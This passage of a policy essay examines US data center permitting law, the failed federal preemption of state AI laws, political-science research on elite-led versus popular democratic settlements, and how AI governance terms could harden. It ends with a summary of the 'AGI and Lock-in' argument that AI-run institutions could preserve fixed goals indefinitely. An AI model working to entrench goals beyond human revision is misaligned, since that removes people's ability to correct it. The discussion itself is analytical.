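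But the bill could not have passed without Democratic votes. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards 2026) reported that fifteen Democratic senators supported it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so three or more of those fifteen could probably have stopped it. In the House, 46 Democrats voted yes. If they had all voted no, the bill would have lost by 222 to 203. The outgoing Republican majority passed the law with help from Democrats who wanted it, even though their party had just won an election against data centers.

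They wanted it mainly for the power lines. Evergreen Action, a climate group, makes this case in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). A high-voltage line needs the approval of every state it crosses and can take up to 17 years to permit, while a gas pipeline takes under three. By the group's figures, the country needs about 5,000 miles of new lines a year to clean up its grid but built about 300 in 2024. Wind and solar farms wait for a connection, so data center developers turn to gas and have proposed about 90 gigawatts of gas plants on their own sites. Faster approval of lines would let data centers use cleaner power from the grid instead. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill considered these reforms vital.

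Supporters also said the law would address voters' complaint about electricity bills. It directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they require. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated that data centers might contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Heinrich had blocked a weaker bill in September because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

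The companies can afford the $55 billion, which comes to $5.5 billion a year. At the record pace of July 2026, private spending on data center construction would be about $78 billion a year, not counting chips, so the payments would equal about 7 percent of it. In a memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026), two academics, Cha and Kircher, argued that the bill would speed up construction against voters' wishes with little or no benefit to affordability.

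Labor unions praised the law, as did business groups such as the Business Roundtable, Blum reported. Construction unions stood to gain from nearly everything in it because their members build pipelines, power lines and data centers. Most large environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, opposed it. The campaign group Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who supports permitting reform, voted against it because it changed historic preservation law in ways that Native American tribes opposed.

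Both sides had a motive to misstate how much the bill would help data centers. Within hours of its release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap cites. Some supporters then insisted it would not help data centers at all, which Heatmap judged untrue. Blum called it "very much a data center bill" because power is the industry's biggest obstacle, though most of the text concerns other things.

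The law resembles a pact in one respect. Clean energy companies got power lines, oil and gas companies got pipelines, and both got protection against a future president withdrawing their permits. Tribes and local opponents of data centers could lobby but had nothing the four senators needed.

### What the law changes for a town

The Sierra Club said the bill "strips away power from communities and Tribes", while Evergreen Action said it would help communities evaluate proposals "before they say yes". These statements concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

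| Decision | Who makes it | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning for a data center | Town or county, under state law | Offers local governments technical advice |
| Environmental review by federal agencies | Federal agencies, after public comment | Narrows reviews, speeds them up and limits lawsuits |
| Power lines between states | States and federal regulators | Strengthens federal regulators when a line is blocked |
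| Who pays to connect a data center | Utilities and their regulators | Requires large data centers to pay for upgrades |
| Use of federal land | Federal agencies | Allows data centers there, in KIRO 7's account of the Senate bill |

Ohio's towns used their zoning vote in November, and Evergreen Action's argument assumes that they can still say no. The National Association of Counties had lobbied to preserve that authority and described its aim in *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*. Residents lose more in the federal process, where they could previously delay a project through a long review or a lawsuit. States also lose some of their ability to hold up a power line (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). Building on federal land is another way around local opposition, since county zoning usually has little force there.

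A law can also weaken a town's bargaining position without removing any of its legal powers, by making it less expensive for a developer to go elsewhere. Suppose a town refuses a data center, and the developer's next-best site would get electricity two years later. For a company that has already borrowed $10 billion at 6 percent, that delay would cost $1.2 billion in interest, so the town could in principle ask for up to that amount. If faster approvals let the other site get electricity a year sooner, the most the town could ask for falls to $600 million.

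In areas short of capacity, a new grid connection commonly takes four to seven years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research summarized in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026). Developers increasingly choose sites by how soon they can get electricity. Pennsylvania had 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data centers in September and only 1.5 gigawatts operating. Many of these projects will never be built, but until there is enough power for more of them, a place that already has it can still ask developers for a lot.

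A company can also sue a town that refuses it, and a small town may run out of money first. In June 2026, Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a bill to limit developers' ability to sue municipalities that reject data centers. The bill, which Axios described in *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026), would also deny federal tax incentives to developers that do not file a binding agreement on community benefits. It would give local governments more leverage than technical advice would, but it did not become law with the permitting act.

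### Who stopped the attempts to block state AI laws

The permitting law left states free to regulate AI models, and some had begun to do so. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law that December. Federal preemption could have cancelled both laws, and its supporters had been trying to pass it since the spring of 2025.

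On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Center for American Progress Action argued in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* that the clause would also have prevented local limits on data centers. That is a broad reading of a clause about AI models and systems, but a company could have tried the argument in court, and Ohio voters might have had their new charters suspended.

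In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of forty attorneys general objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a milder five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Blackburn and Cantwell moved to strike the clause, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the clause once it was clear they had lost. The governors' protest and Blackburn's change of mind were the main reasons the ban failed.

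House leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill but gave up in early December after objections from both parties. On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money. The state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. New York's governor signed that state's AI law about a week after the order.

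The order also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety and data centers. The White House was therefore prepared to leave states some power over data centers while taking away their power over AI models. The data center exception did not cover general permitting reform, the kind of law that Congress passed a year later.

By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering something in return. The House clause of 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which made it hard to defend to anyone who wanted AI regulated. On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a federal system for governing advanced AI, the trade magazine ENR reported. The White House also offered a trade that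 month, rather than only a ban on state rules. The FRONTIER Act in July and a Senate draft in September also proposed national rules that would override state ones.

None of these proposals reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and by December the three leading bills all left stronger state laws in place. In legal terms, they set a floor rather than a ceiling. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an accident and a state gave them 24, a floor would leave the state's deadline standing, but a ceiling would replace it with the federal one. The reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft in October had shown sponsors what they might lose by proposing a ceiling. The election probably mattered more, since from January a federal AI law would need the support of Democratic majorities.

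Voters helped to stop preemption, but mostly at the end and indirectly. For the first year, state officials and a few senators blocked it, many of them Republicans defending their states' powers against their own party's president. Two attorneys general obtained terms from OpenAI by roughly the same route. The result is also provisional, because Congress still had several weeks left in December 2026, and the permitting law shows how much it can do in that time.

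### Power over buildings and power over models

The November votes gave residents a say in where AI companies build, but settled none of the founding terms. A town would struggle to use its control over a site to influence those terms, because American courts expect the conditions on a land-use permit to relate to the project's effects, such as traffic, noise or water. A council that approved a data center only if its owner let outsiders test the models inside would probably lose a lawsuit.

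The companies can also build elsewhere. Even if every state in Goldman's group banned new data centers, more than half of planned capacity would remain, and the Gulf states are eager for more data centers. Two enormous Texas sites were already under construction when Hinojosa won, including a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic. A single town's refusal moves a data center to another site, but refusals across many states might slow the overall growth of computing power.

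A general slowdown could preserve the public's leverage for a few more years, but opponents of data centers seldom mention that it would also favor the companies that are already ahead. Those companies own the existing data centers, which become more valuable if nobody can build new ones. A moratorium without rules for AI models could therefore leave fewer firms in control of the models.

State legislatures are better placed than towns to combine the two kinds of power, because they can regulate both the data center and the company. California has a law on models, but developers can put their data centers elsewhere. Texas has the sites and a sales tax exemption worth a large sum to developers. James Talarico, the state's new U.S. senator, has called for ending that exemption, and Crowley wants to abolish Wisconsin's. A legislature could instead keep the exemption only for developers that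 accept independent safety tests. States usually have more freedom to attach conditions to a subsidy than to a building permit, and a company that disliked the terms could decline the money. Ranchers worried about their wells and people worried about the models would then have a reason to support the same bill.

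## What history shows about settlements made from above and from below

AI settlements are too new to show whether terms won by outside pressure tend to be better than terms insiders write alone, or to last longer. The best evidence comes from political scientists who have compared new democracies. Most of them find that democracies with mass movements behind them last longer, but they disagree about whether popular involvement improves the terms. Nobody has fully separated the effect of the movements from the effect of the conditions that produced them.

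### How often the pressure came from below

Economic demands from poorer groups helped bring about roughly half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016), in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, examined why the old rulers gave way in the transitions recorded in two standard datasets. They attributed a transition to distributive conflict if it met two conditions. Poorer groups, or parties and unions acting for them, had to threaten the rulers' hold on power with demands that were at least partly economic. The rulers also had to fall as a result, or make concessions because repression was becoming too damaging. They classed all other transitions as elite-led. Distributive conflict accounted for 42 of the 79 transitions in one dataset and 36 of the 73 in the other.

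The count tested theories such as Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which the rich share power because they fear a revolution. An earlier version, *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012), covered 1980 to 2000 and reported slightly higher shares of 55 and 58 percent. It stressed that its criteria were generous to the theory, since riots, land seizures and separatist movements counted as fitting it as long as demands for redistribution played some part. More than 40 percent of the transitions still did not fit. In those cases, foreign governments or donors pushed the rulers out, rivals within the elite displaced them, or the rulers held elections because they expected to control what followed.

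An elite-led transition could still involve enormous crowds. Czechoslovakia in 1989 and Serbia in 2000 are both classed as elite-led, because the researchers excluded protests that were not about distribution or did not much affect the rulers' decision. Poland in 1989 is in the other category, although its government and Solidarity negotiated the terms. The figures therefore show why rulers made concessions, but not who then wrote the terms. Old regimes nearly always helped write them. Mainwaring observed that every authoritarian government in the transitions of the time kept some influence over what came next. Even Argentina's generals protected some of their interests after their defeat in the Falklands.

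The count's main weakness is that scholars disagree about what a transition is. In *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) report that only 55 percent of the transitions in one dataset also appear in the other, even allowing for a two-year difference in dates. They warn that a result based on one measure of democracy may disappear with another, and doubt that any single theory will explain all the cases.

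### How long the new democracies lasted

In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that popular movements had seldom, if ever, founded democracies that lasted. Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested this claim in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018) on 112 new democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. Kadivar used survival analysis to estimate the risk that a democracy would break down in a given year if it had lasted until then. The longer people had mobilized before the transition, the lower this risk was afterwards, and the longest-lasting democracies followed sustained unarmed uprisings.

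Kadivar attributes this to organization. A campaign that lasts for years under repression needs local committees, a way to settle disputes and leaders people will follow, whereas a crowd can gather for a week with little of this. After the transition, these organizations supply politicians, keep the new government in touch with its supporters and can oppose it if it abuses its power. Egypt, which is too recent for Kadivar's data, fits the pattern. President Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011 after 18 days of protest, and the army overthrew his elected successor in 2013.

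The Czech case does not fit the theory, because the Velvet Revolution took about six weeks and Czech democracy has lasted for more than three decades. *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review in Political Science Quarterly of Kadivar's later book on the subject, objected that the theory does not explain why democracy has lasted in some countries with short periods of mobilization but not in others.

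Markus Bayer, Felix Bethke and Daniel Lambach reached a similar result in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (2016). They also used survival analysis, and then compared democracies that had a nonviolent campaign during the transition with similar ones that did not. Those with a campaign survived substantially longer. A widely quoted summary of the results puts their typical life at 47 years, compared with nine for democracies that began without any resistance campaign and five for those that followed a violent one. Most democracies born of nonviolent campaigns date from after 1974, so researchers have observed few of them for 47 years. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the finding that these democracies last much longer.

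Bayer, Bethke and Lambach think that habits formed in a nonviolent campaign, such as compromise and broad participation, carry over into the new democracy. Kadivar's slightly different explanation depends on how long people had to organize. A short, peaceful campaign should help the new democracy if they are right, but not much if he is. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because long unarmed campaigns usually build both the habits and the organizations.

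Whether a democracy survives is a poor measure of what it does for its people, so Bethke and Jonathan Pinckney studied the quality of democracy. They found that nonviolent resistance improved it, mainly through freer expression and more freedom for associations. Kadivar, Adaner Usmani and Benjamin Bradlow found broader benefits in their working paper, *The Long March*. According to the Watson Institute's account of the paper, prolonged unarmed mobilization before a transition led to progress on all five dimensions they measured, including how equally citizens share power. People who force their way in seem fairly likely to win the right to keep speaking and organizing, but the evidence that they also win a more equal share of power is weaker.

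A democracy can also last because its leaders never challenge anyone strong enough to end it. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, argued that such stability is not progress. To become fully democratic, a country often has to remove the guarantees that persuaded its old rulers to leave, such as an army free from civilian control or unelected seats in the legislature, and removing them can be risky. An AI agreement might likewise last for decades because no government dared to reopen it, so its survival alone would not make it a success.

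### Whether popular involvement improves the terms

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo traced how outgoing rulers protect themselves through constitutions, using data from around the world since 1800 and case studies of Chile and Sweden. The rulers may choose a voting system that favors their supporters, appoint some of the legislators, grant themselves legal immunity or design the constitutional court. They can then require a supermajority for any change. By Albertus and Menaldo's count, more than two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under a constitution that the outgoing regime had written. These democracies redistributed less than others, and members of the old elite often stayed rich and influential.

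The book opens with South Africa, which Kadivar used to make nearly the opposite argument. Kadivar credits the durability of its democracy to the long mobilization against apartheid. Albertus and Menaldo write that the outgoing government was "largely in the driver's seat". It was to share power in the cabinet for the first five years despite its lack of popular support. A sunset clause protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants, most of them white, from replacement. Two decades later, Black South Africans made up 80 percent of the population but earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did.

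The two accounts can be reconciled, because one is about whether democracy survived and the other is about who benefited from it. The guarantees may have helped democracy survive by giving white officers and officials less reason to resist. But Albertus and Menaldo probably overstate the old government's power. South Africans of all races elected the assembly that wrote the permanent constitution of 1996, although the assembly had to respect principles that the parties had negotiated beforehand. The constitution also can't explain all of the inequality that followed. An elite strong enough to write one would probably have kept much of its wealth without it, so the text may partly reflect that strength.

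Old rulers may write terms that suit themselves, but Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, doubt that letting the public write them instead is enough. They examined constitutions from around the world between 1900 and 2015 to see whether several political groups, each with its own base of support, had agreed on the text. They compared how democracy changed after such constitutions with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. Liberal democracy, which protects opponents as well as holding elections, improved when the groups had agreed.

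Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer think this is because groups that share power while writing a constitution expect to lose it sometimes, so they want protection from whoever holds the presidency next. The benefit was greatest in the short term. If one group later becomes much stronger, it can go back on the bargain. The comparison assumes that without the new constitution, democracy would have followed the same path as elsewhere. That assumption is shaky because countries tend to write constitutions during other important changes. A country whose parties are evenly matched might also protect its opposition without a formal agreement.

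Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi make the best-known case for direct participation in *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015). They studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy improved in 62 countries after a new constitution, but stayed the same or declined in 70. They divided constitution-making into three stages and rated each one as imposed, popular or mixed.

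1. In the convening stage, which the article called drafting, someone chooses the people who will write the text, and they produce a draft.
2. In the debate stage, an assembly or the public discusses the draft.
3. In the ratification stage, a legislature or the voters accept or reject it.

Participation in the convening stage had a much larger effect on later democracy than participation afterwards. Eisenstadt and colleagues concluded that a referendum is unlikely to make up for the "original sin" of a closed beginning. The people who write the draft decide which questions it covers, and voters who see only the final text must accept or reject all of it. However, a government willing to let citizens choose the drafters is probably more democratic to begin with than one that appoints them itself, so democracy might have improved there anyway.

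Negretto praised the researchers' later book, *Constituents before Assembly*, as the first to provide empirical support for the democratizing effect of citizen involvement. Four years after it came out, he and Sánchez-Talanquer argued against the view that only direct popular involvement can deepen democracy. The two findings still overlap, because citizens usually take part in the convening stage by electing an assembly, and an election can bring in several groups with their own followings. The public then helps choose who writes the text and has representatives who can refuse to sign it.

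### Two pacts that kept outsiders out

Venezuela and Colombia both began long periods of elected government in 1958 with pacts that denied some groups a share of power. Venezuela's Punto Fijo pact gave guarantees to three parties, the army, the Church and business, but left out the Communists. The three-party coalition broke up in 1960, when Unión Republicana Democrática left in a dispute over Cuba. But Acción Democrática handed the presidency to COPEI peacefully in 1969, and no other party's candidate won it until 1993.

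Part of the excluded left took up arms. Communists and young radicals who had broken with Acción Democrática began a guerrilla war in the early 1960s, and left-wing officers led revolts at two naval bases in 1962. Exclusion was one cause, and another was Cuba's revolution, which had persuaded many young Latin Americans that guerrillas could win. Venezuela's guerrillas never came close to winning, and in 1969 President Rafael Caldera, who had signed the pact as COPEI's leader, legalized the Communist Party and offered the fighters an amnesty.

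The two parties lost their dominance after oil revenue, which had paid for many of the guarantees, fell in the 1980s. In February 1989 the government raised fuel prices and bus fares as part of an austerity program. Riots followed, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, attempted a coup in 1992. The two parties' candidates won 93 percent of the vote in the 1988 presidential election but only 46 percent in 1993, when Caldera returned to office by running against the party he had founded. Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution the following year.

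Venezuela's political settlement lasted forty years, a long time for such an arrangement, and elections were competitive throughout, while soldiers ruled many neighboring countries. The system probably fell because the two main parties controlled so many jobs and contracts that no established party was ready to replace them when voters turned against both. The exclusion of the Communists did not bring it down.

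Colombia's pact was far more rigid. From the late 1940s, supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a civil war, La Violencia, in which around 200,000 people died. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power in 1953. Leaders of the two parties met in Spain in 1956 and 1957 to plan a joint return to civilian rule, and a wave of strikes and business closures drove Rojas out in May 1957. Under their agreement, the National Front, the parties split Congress, the cabinet and public jobs equally, however people voted, and took turns in the presidency for sixteen years. Most laws needed a two-thirds majority in Congress, so either party could block them.

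No other party could hold office. Outsiders had to run as Liberals or Conservatives, and turnout in congressional elections fell from about 69 percent in 1958 to about 37 percent in 1964. In 1970 Rojas ran for president as a Conservative and lost to the National Front's candidate by less than two percentage points. Many of his supporters believed that the government had stolen the election, and some later helped found a guerrilla group, M-19, named after the date of the vote, April 19. Two larger guerrilla forces, the FARC and the ELN, had begun fighting in the 1960s.

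The pact largely achieved its main purpose, which was to stop Liberals and Conservatives from killing each other. How far it caused the guerrilla wars is less clear. The FARC grew out of armed peasant groups that were older than the National Front, and disputes over land would have continued under a more open system. But the pact's rules denied people with those grievances a legal party of their own, which made the guerrillas' case for fighting more convincing.

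The National Front ended gradually. The parties competed openly for the presidency and Congress in 1974, but they continued to share the cabinet until 1986. Colombia also illustrates the argument about stages. In December 1957, about 95 percent of voters approved the pact in a plebiscite, after party leaders had already settled its terms. In December 1990, voters instead elected an assembly to write a new constitution. M-19, which had laid down its arms that March, won 19 of the 70 elected seats, and its leader became one of the assembly's three presidents. The 1991 constitution ended what remained of the two parties' guaranteed share of government, but the FARC kept fighting until a peace agreement in 2016.

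Venezuelans also elected an assembly, in 1999, with worse results. The voting system gave Chávez's supporters more than 90 percent of the seats, well above their share of the vote, and they wrote a constitution that strengthened the presidency. No party had a majority in Colombia's assembly. This contrast supports Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's argument, since voters elected both assemblies but only Colombia's required rivals to agree.

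### Whether the route caused the result

A country's existing conditions affect which route it takes to democracy, so outcomes that seem to result from the route may result from those conditions instead. The most obvious such condition is the strength of civil society, meaning unions, churches, associations and other groups outside the government. Where these groups are strong, people can organize a mass movement, and they can also defend a democracy once they have one. The invented figures below describe 100 new democracies in which mobilization has no effect.

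| Civil society | Survived after mobilization | Survived without mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Weak | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All countries | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Mobilization makes no difference in either row, but in the totals it seems to raise survival by 24 percentage points because most of the mobilized countries already had a strong civil society. A researcher who could measure civil society well would compare countries within each row and find no effect. Bayer, Bethke and Lambach tried to do this by matching similar countries, but matching works only for traits that researchers have measured, and nobody has a good count of how many Venezuelans trusted their union leaders in 1957.

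Kadivar's findings partly answer this objection. If long campaigns build new organizations, mobilization is one cause of a strong civil society, and comparing only countries whose civil societies were equally strong at the end of the campaign would hide part of mobilization's effect. The researcher would need to know how strong the organizations were before the protests began, which is when they are hardest to measure under a dictatorship.

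The same problem affects elite-led transitions. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that rulers may leave on their own terms because they face little threat from below. They add that where poor people lack unions and strong parties, politicians can more easily buy votes and control elections after the transition. Weak unions and parties could then explain both why the exit was orderly and why the democracy that followed was disappointing, in which case a more confrontational exit might not have helped.

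Pacts have the opposite problem, because leaders are most likely to sign one when they fear a civil war or a coup. Later trouble in those countries does not show that the pacts caused it. Colombia's leaders signed after a civil war, so comparing its later troubles with a peaceful neighbor's record would be biased against the pact. The right comparison is with how Colombia would have fared from 1958 without a pact, which nobody can observe.

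Studies of democratic survival also leave out movements that failed, such as those that ended in a massacre instead of an election, because they produced no new democracy to include. The studies are therefore evidence about what may follow if the public forces its way in, but not about how likely it is to succeed.

That chance has varied widely over time. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019, and let the estimated effect of a campaign vary by year. Mobilization made a transition more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with a peak just before 2000, but they found no reliable effect before or after that period. To test whether a few famous cases explained this pattern, they changed the outcomes of randomly chosen campaigns. The peak noticeably flattened only after they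 recoded more than 20 successes as failures. The evidence for the later decline is weaker, because recoding about ten failures as successes would remove much of it.

Except for a few of the earliest, Haggard, Kaufman and Teo's cases all fall within this unusual period, and so do many of Kadivar's. Dahl and colleagues could not explain the change by where protests took place, how the movements behaved or how harshly governments responded. They suspect that rulers' incentives and the international environment matter more. Movements in the 1990s benefited from the Soviet Union's collapse and from foreign donors who wanted elections, and a movement today may have neither advantage.

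### What could carry over to AI

The survival figures are the least useful for AI because they depend on regime change. They measure how long a new democracy lasts before a coup or a crackdown, often in a poor country. Haggard and Kaufman cite a well-known finding that no democracy had ever broken down once income per person passed $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. The United States is far richer, although scholars are less sure than they once were that wealth protects a democracy. An AI law can fail without any threat to democracy, for instance if Congress repeals it or an agency stops enforcing it. None of these researchers tested whether laws passed under mass pressure last longer than laws written by insiders. Haggard, Kaufman and Teo's count also depends on regime change, since it describes dictators giving up office.

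Kadivar's explanation is more likely to apply to AI because it does not require a dictator. Someone has to notice when a developer breaks its promises and be able to do something about it. A union or a consumer group with permanent staff could do that for years. A march of a thousand people can put AI in the news, but it doesn't provide this lasting oversight unless the marchers join or found an organization.

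The argument for entering early probably applies to AI too, since whoever drafts a licensing law also decides what it leaves out. The many groups that commented on the EU's code of practice did not write it, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had chosen its main terms before even the early outline came out. A group that wants a profit share or a veto for workers would gain more from helping to choose the drafters than from a longer comment period. This is an inference from constitutions, and nobody has tested it on technology law.

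Albertus and Menaldo's warning applies wherever a group can write rules for itself. Generals wanted immunity and seats for appointed senators, and developers might want limits on their liability, a say in who inspects them or a clause overriding state laws. It is less certain what outsiders can do about such terms. The excluded groups in Colombia could hide in the mountains and fight, which did terrible harm to everyone. Voters shut out of an AI settlement have a much better way to regain influence, as long as the political parties disagree about AI.

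Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's result may apply more strongly to AI than to constitutions, because the balance of power behind an agreement could change much faster. The balance between Venezuela's parties took decades to change decisively, but a leading AI developer might become much stronger within a few years.

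## Whether an AI settlement would harden or be renegotiated

A party that grows stronger after signing an agreement will usually want better terms, and an outsider will want to be included. Their chances depend on how hard the terms have become to change. Laws can protect the terms, people can come to depend on them financially, and AI systems might eventually enforce them without human help. The United States strengthened the legal protection in December 2026, when Congress made federal permits much harder to withdraw.

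### How the permitting law protects permits

Section 1401 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act bars federal agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a federal permit in effect on or after November 6, 2026. Most of the public argument over the Act concerned what companies could build, but Waxman (2026), in *The New Rules of Permitting*, thought this clause mattered more because it determines "whose decisions last". Section 1401 covers projects of every kind, as long as the sponsor is not the federal government. A data center on federal land and a pipeline supplying its gas turbines would probably both qualify.

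Congress had a recent reason to write the clause. In October the Trump administration was trying for the second time to withdraw the permit for a $5 billion offshore wind farm that was already operating (Farber, *Blowing in the Wind*, 2026). Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) explains that senators wanted to stop presidents from discriminating against projects they dislike.

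Agencies can still act in some situations, including these:

- A court decision requires the change.
- The developer obtained the permit by fraud.
- The developer has broken the permit's terms.
- The project threatens harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". The agency may then address only that harm.
- The agency acts "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation".

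Senators added the last exception in November, and lawyers disagree about what it means. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supports the law, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to answer objections from seventeen state attorneys general. The firm reads the exception as covering laws and regulations that apply generally, so a stricter pollution standard would still bind a gas plant that already had a permit. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, thought no one could know how courts would interpret the exception. Senators also added a clause stating that the section does not limit any authority under other laws. Earthjustice expects judges to reject a broad reading of that clause, because such a reading might cancel the rest of the section. Courts may well give both additions some effect without letting them cancel the section. An agency could then require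 every large data center to report its training runs, but it could not single out one developer and revoke its permit.

The exception for court decisions may not help a later government much. It cannot sue itself, as Earthjustice's *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits* (2026) pointed out, so someone else must bring the case. The time limit for suing over an energy project has also fallen from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Even a successful suit over a careless environmental review no longer stops construction, because Section 1110 lets the judge do no more than send the review back to the agency. Arnold & Porter notes that the usual remedies still apply in suits under most other statutes.

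The September draft also protected an agency's finding that a project needs no permit. Jaramillo (2026), in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*, worried about protecting such findings because they receive much less scrutiny than a permit. Some data centers run on portable gas turbines, and the Environmental Protection Agency has considered treating these like construction equipment, which needs no site permit. If the agency sent an owner a letter saying that no permit was needed, a later administration might be unable to withdraw it, even though nobody had studied the pollution at that site. Arnold & Porter thinks courts are unlikely to protect decisions that were never final or never made public.

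The law also lets a developer who proves that an agency acted in bad faith under Section 1401 collect 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*. On a $10 billion data center, that would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The law does not define bad faith. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, predicted that agencies would not try to use the exceptions for fear of having to pay.

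Section 1402 protects whole industries. Suppose agencies have rejected 10 percent of data center applications over the past ten years, and a new president who wants to slow AI has them reject 40 percent. A developer who proved that the government was deliberately rejecting its kind of project in bad faith could collect 50 to 100 percent of the expected construction costs. Earthjustice welcomed the change from a five-year comparison to a ten-year one because Trump's second term alone would no longer set the standard. It also noted that two terms of similar policy would still heavily constrain the next president.

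Neither section governs who may train a model, but together they limit how a president could slow AI without a new statute. Withholding permits, an obvious first step, could now cost billions. An order to run data centers at half capacity while scientists studied a dangerous model might also fail, because the danger could be serious but not immediate.

Section 1401 binds agencies but not Congress, which can amend it at any time. Groetzinger lists fixes proposed by Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee. They would close the "forever-permit loophole", restore judges' power to stop illegal projects, require a full review of data centers on public land, strengthen the position of Native American tribes, and protect the science behind endangered species decisions. The new Congress could pass them from January 2027, but Trump can veto them until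 January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters could attach the fixes to a spending bill that he needs. If that fails, agencies will have two more years to issue protected permits, and developers will have two years to build under them.

### Money already spent

A company can lose bargaining power once its project is finished. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied foreign mining and oil companies, called this common problem the "obsolescing bargain". The host government has to offer good terms to attract the investment, but once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Venezuela's settlement of 1958 left foreign oil companies in place, but the country nationalized the industry in 1976. Governments should likewise gain bargaining power over companies that have already built data centers.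 Section 1401 gives up part of the federal government's advantage.

Governments can also lose the advantage by becoming dependent on the project. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gets well over a third of its local tax revenue from them. A county that has hired teachers with that money cannot easily oppose the data centers. Supply contracts extend the dependence to other companies and their lenders. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build the data centers. Oracle's lenders would have a financial reason to oppose a law limiting training runs, whatever they thought about AI.

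Pensions give ordinary people a similar interest. In 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A pension fund with $60 billion invested in that index would have had about $20 billion in those seven. If a new rule cut the seven companies' value by 30 percent, the fund would lose $6 billion. A public wealth fund like the one OpenAI has suggested would have the same effect on a larger scale. It would give people a share of the gains from AI, but also a reason to vote against any rule that lowered their dividend.

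This kind of hardening is strongest where the investment lasts and the customer has no alternative. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but the most advanced chips are outdated within several years, so developers have to keep buying new ones. Each purchase gives a government that controls exports a chance to ask for new terms. The Defense Department could break with Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to supply a substitute.

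### Instructions that machines carry out

Laws and investments still depend on people, who change their minds and eventually die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove this dependence, so that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Their argument begins with the claim that human institutions lose track of what their founders wanted, while a computer can keep an exact copy of its instructions. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point. A computer that follows the majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in a million, and one that uses five copies will be wrong about once in 100 million. Regular repairs stop the errors from accumulating.

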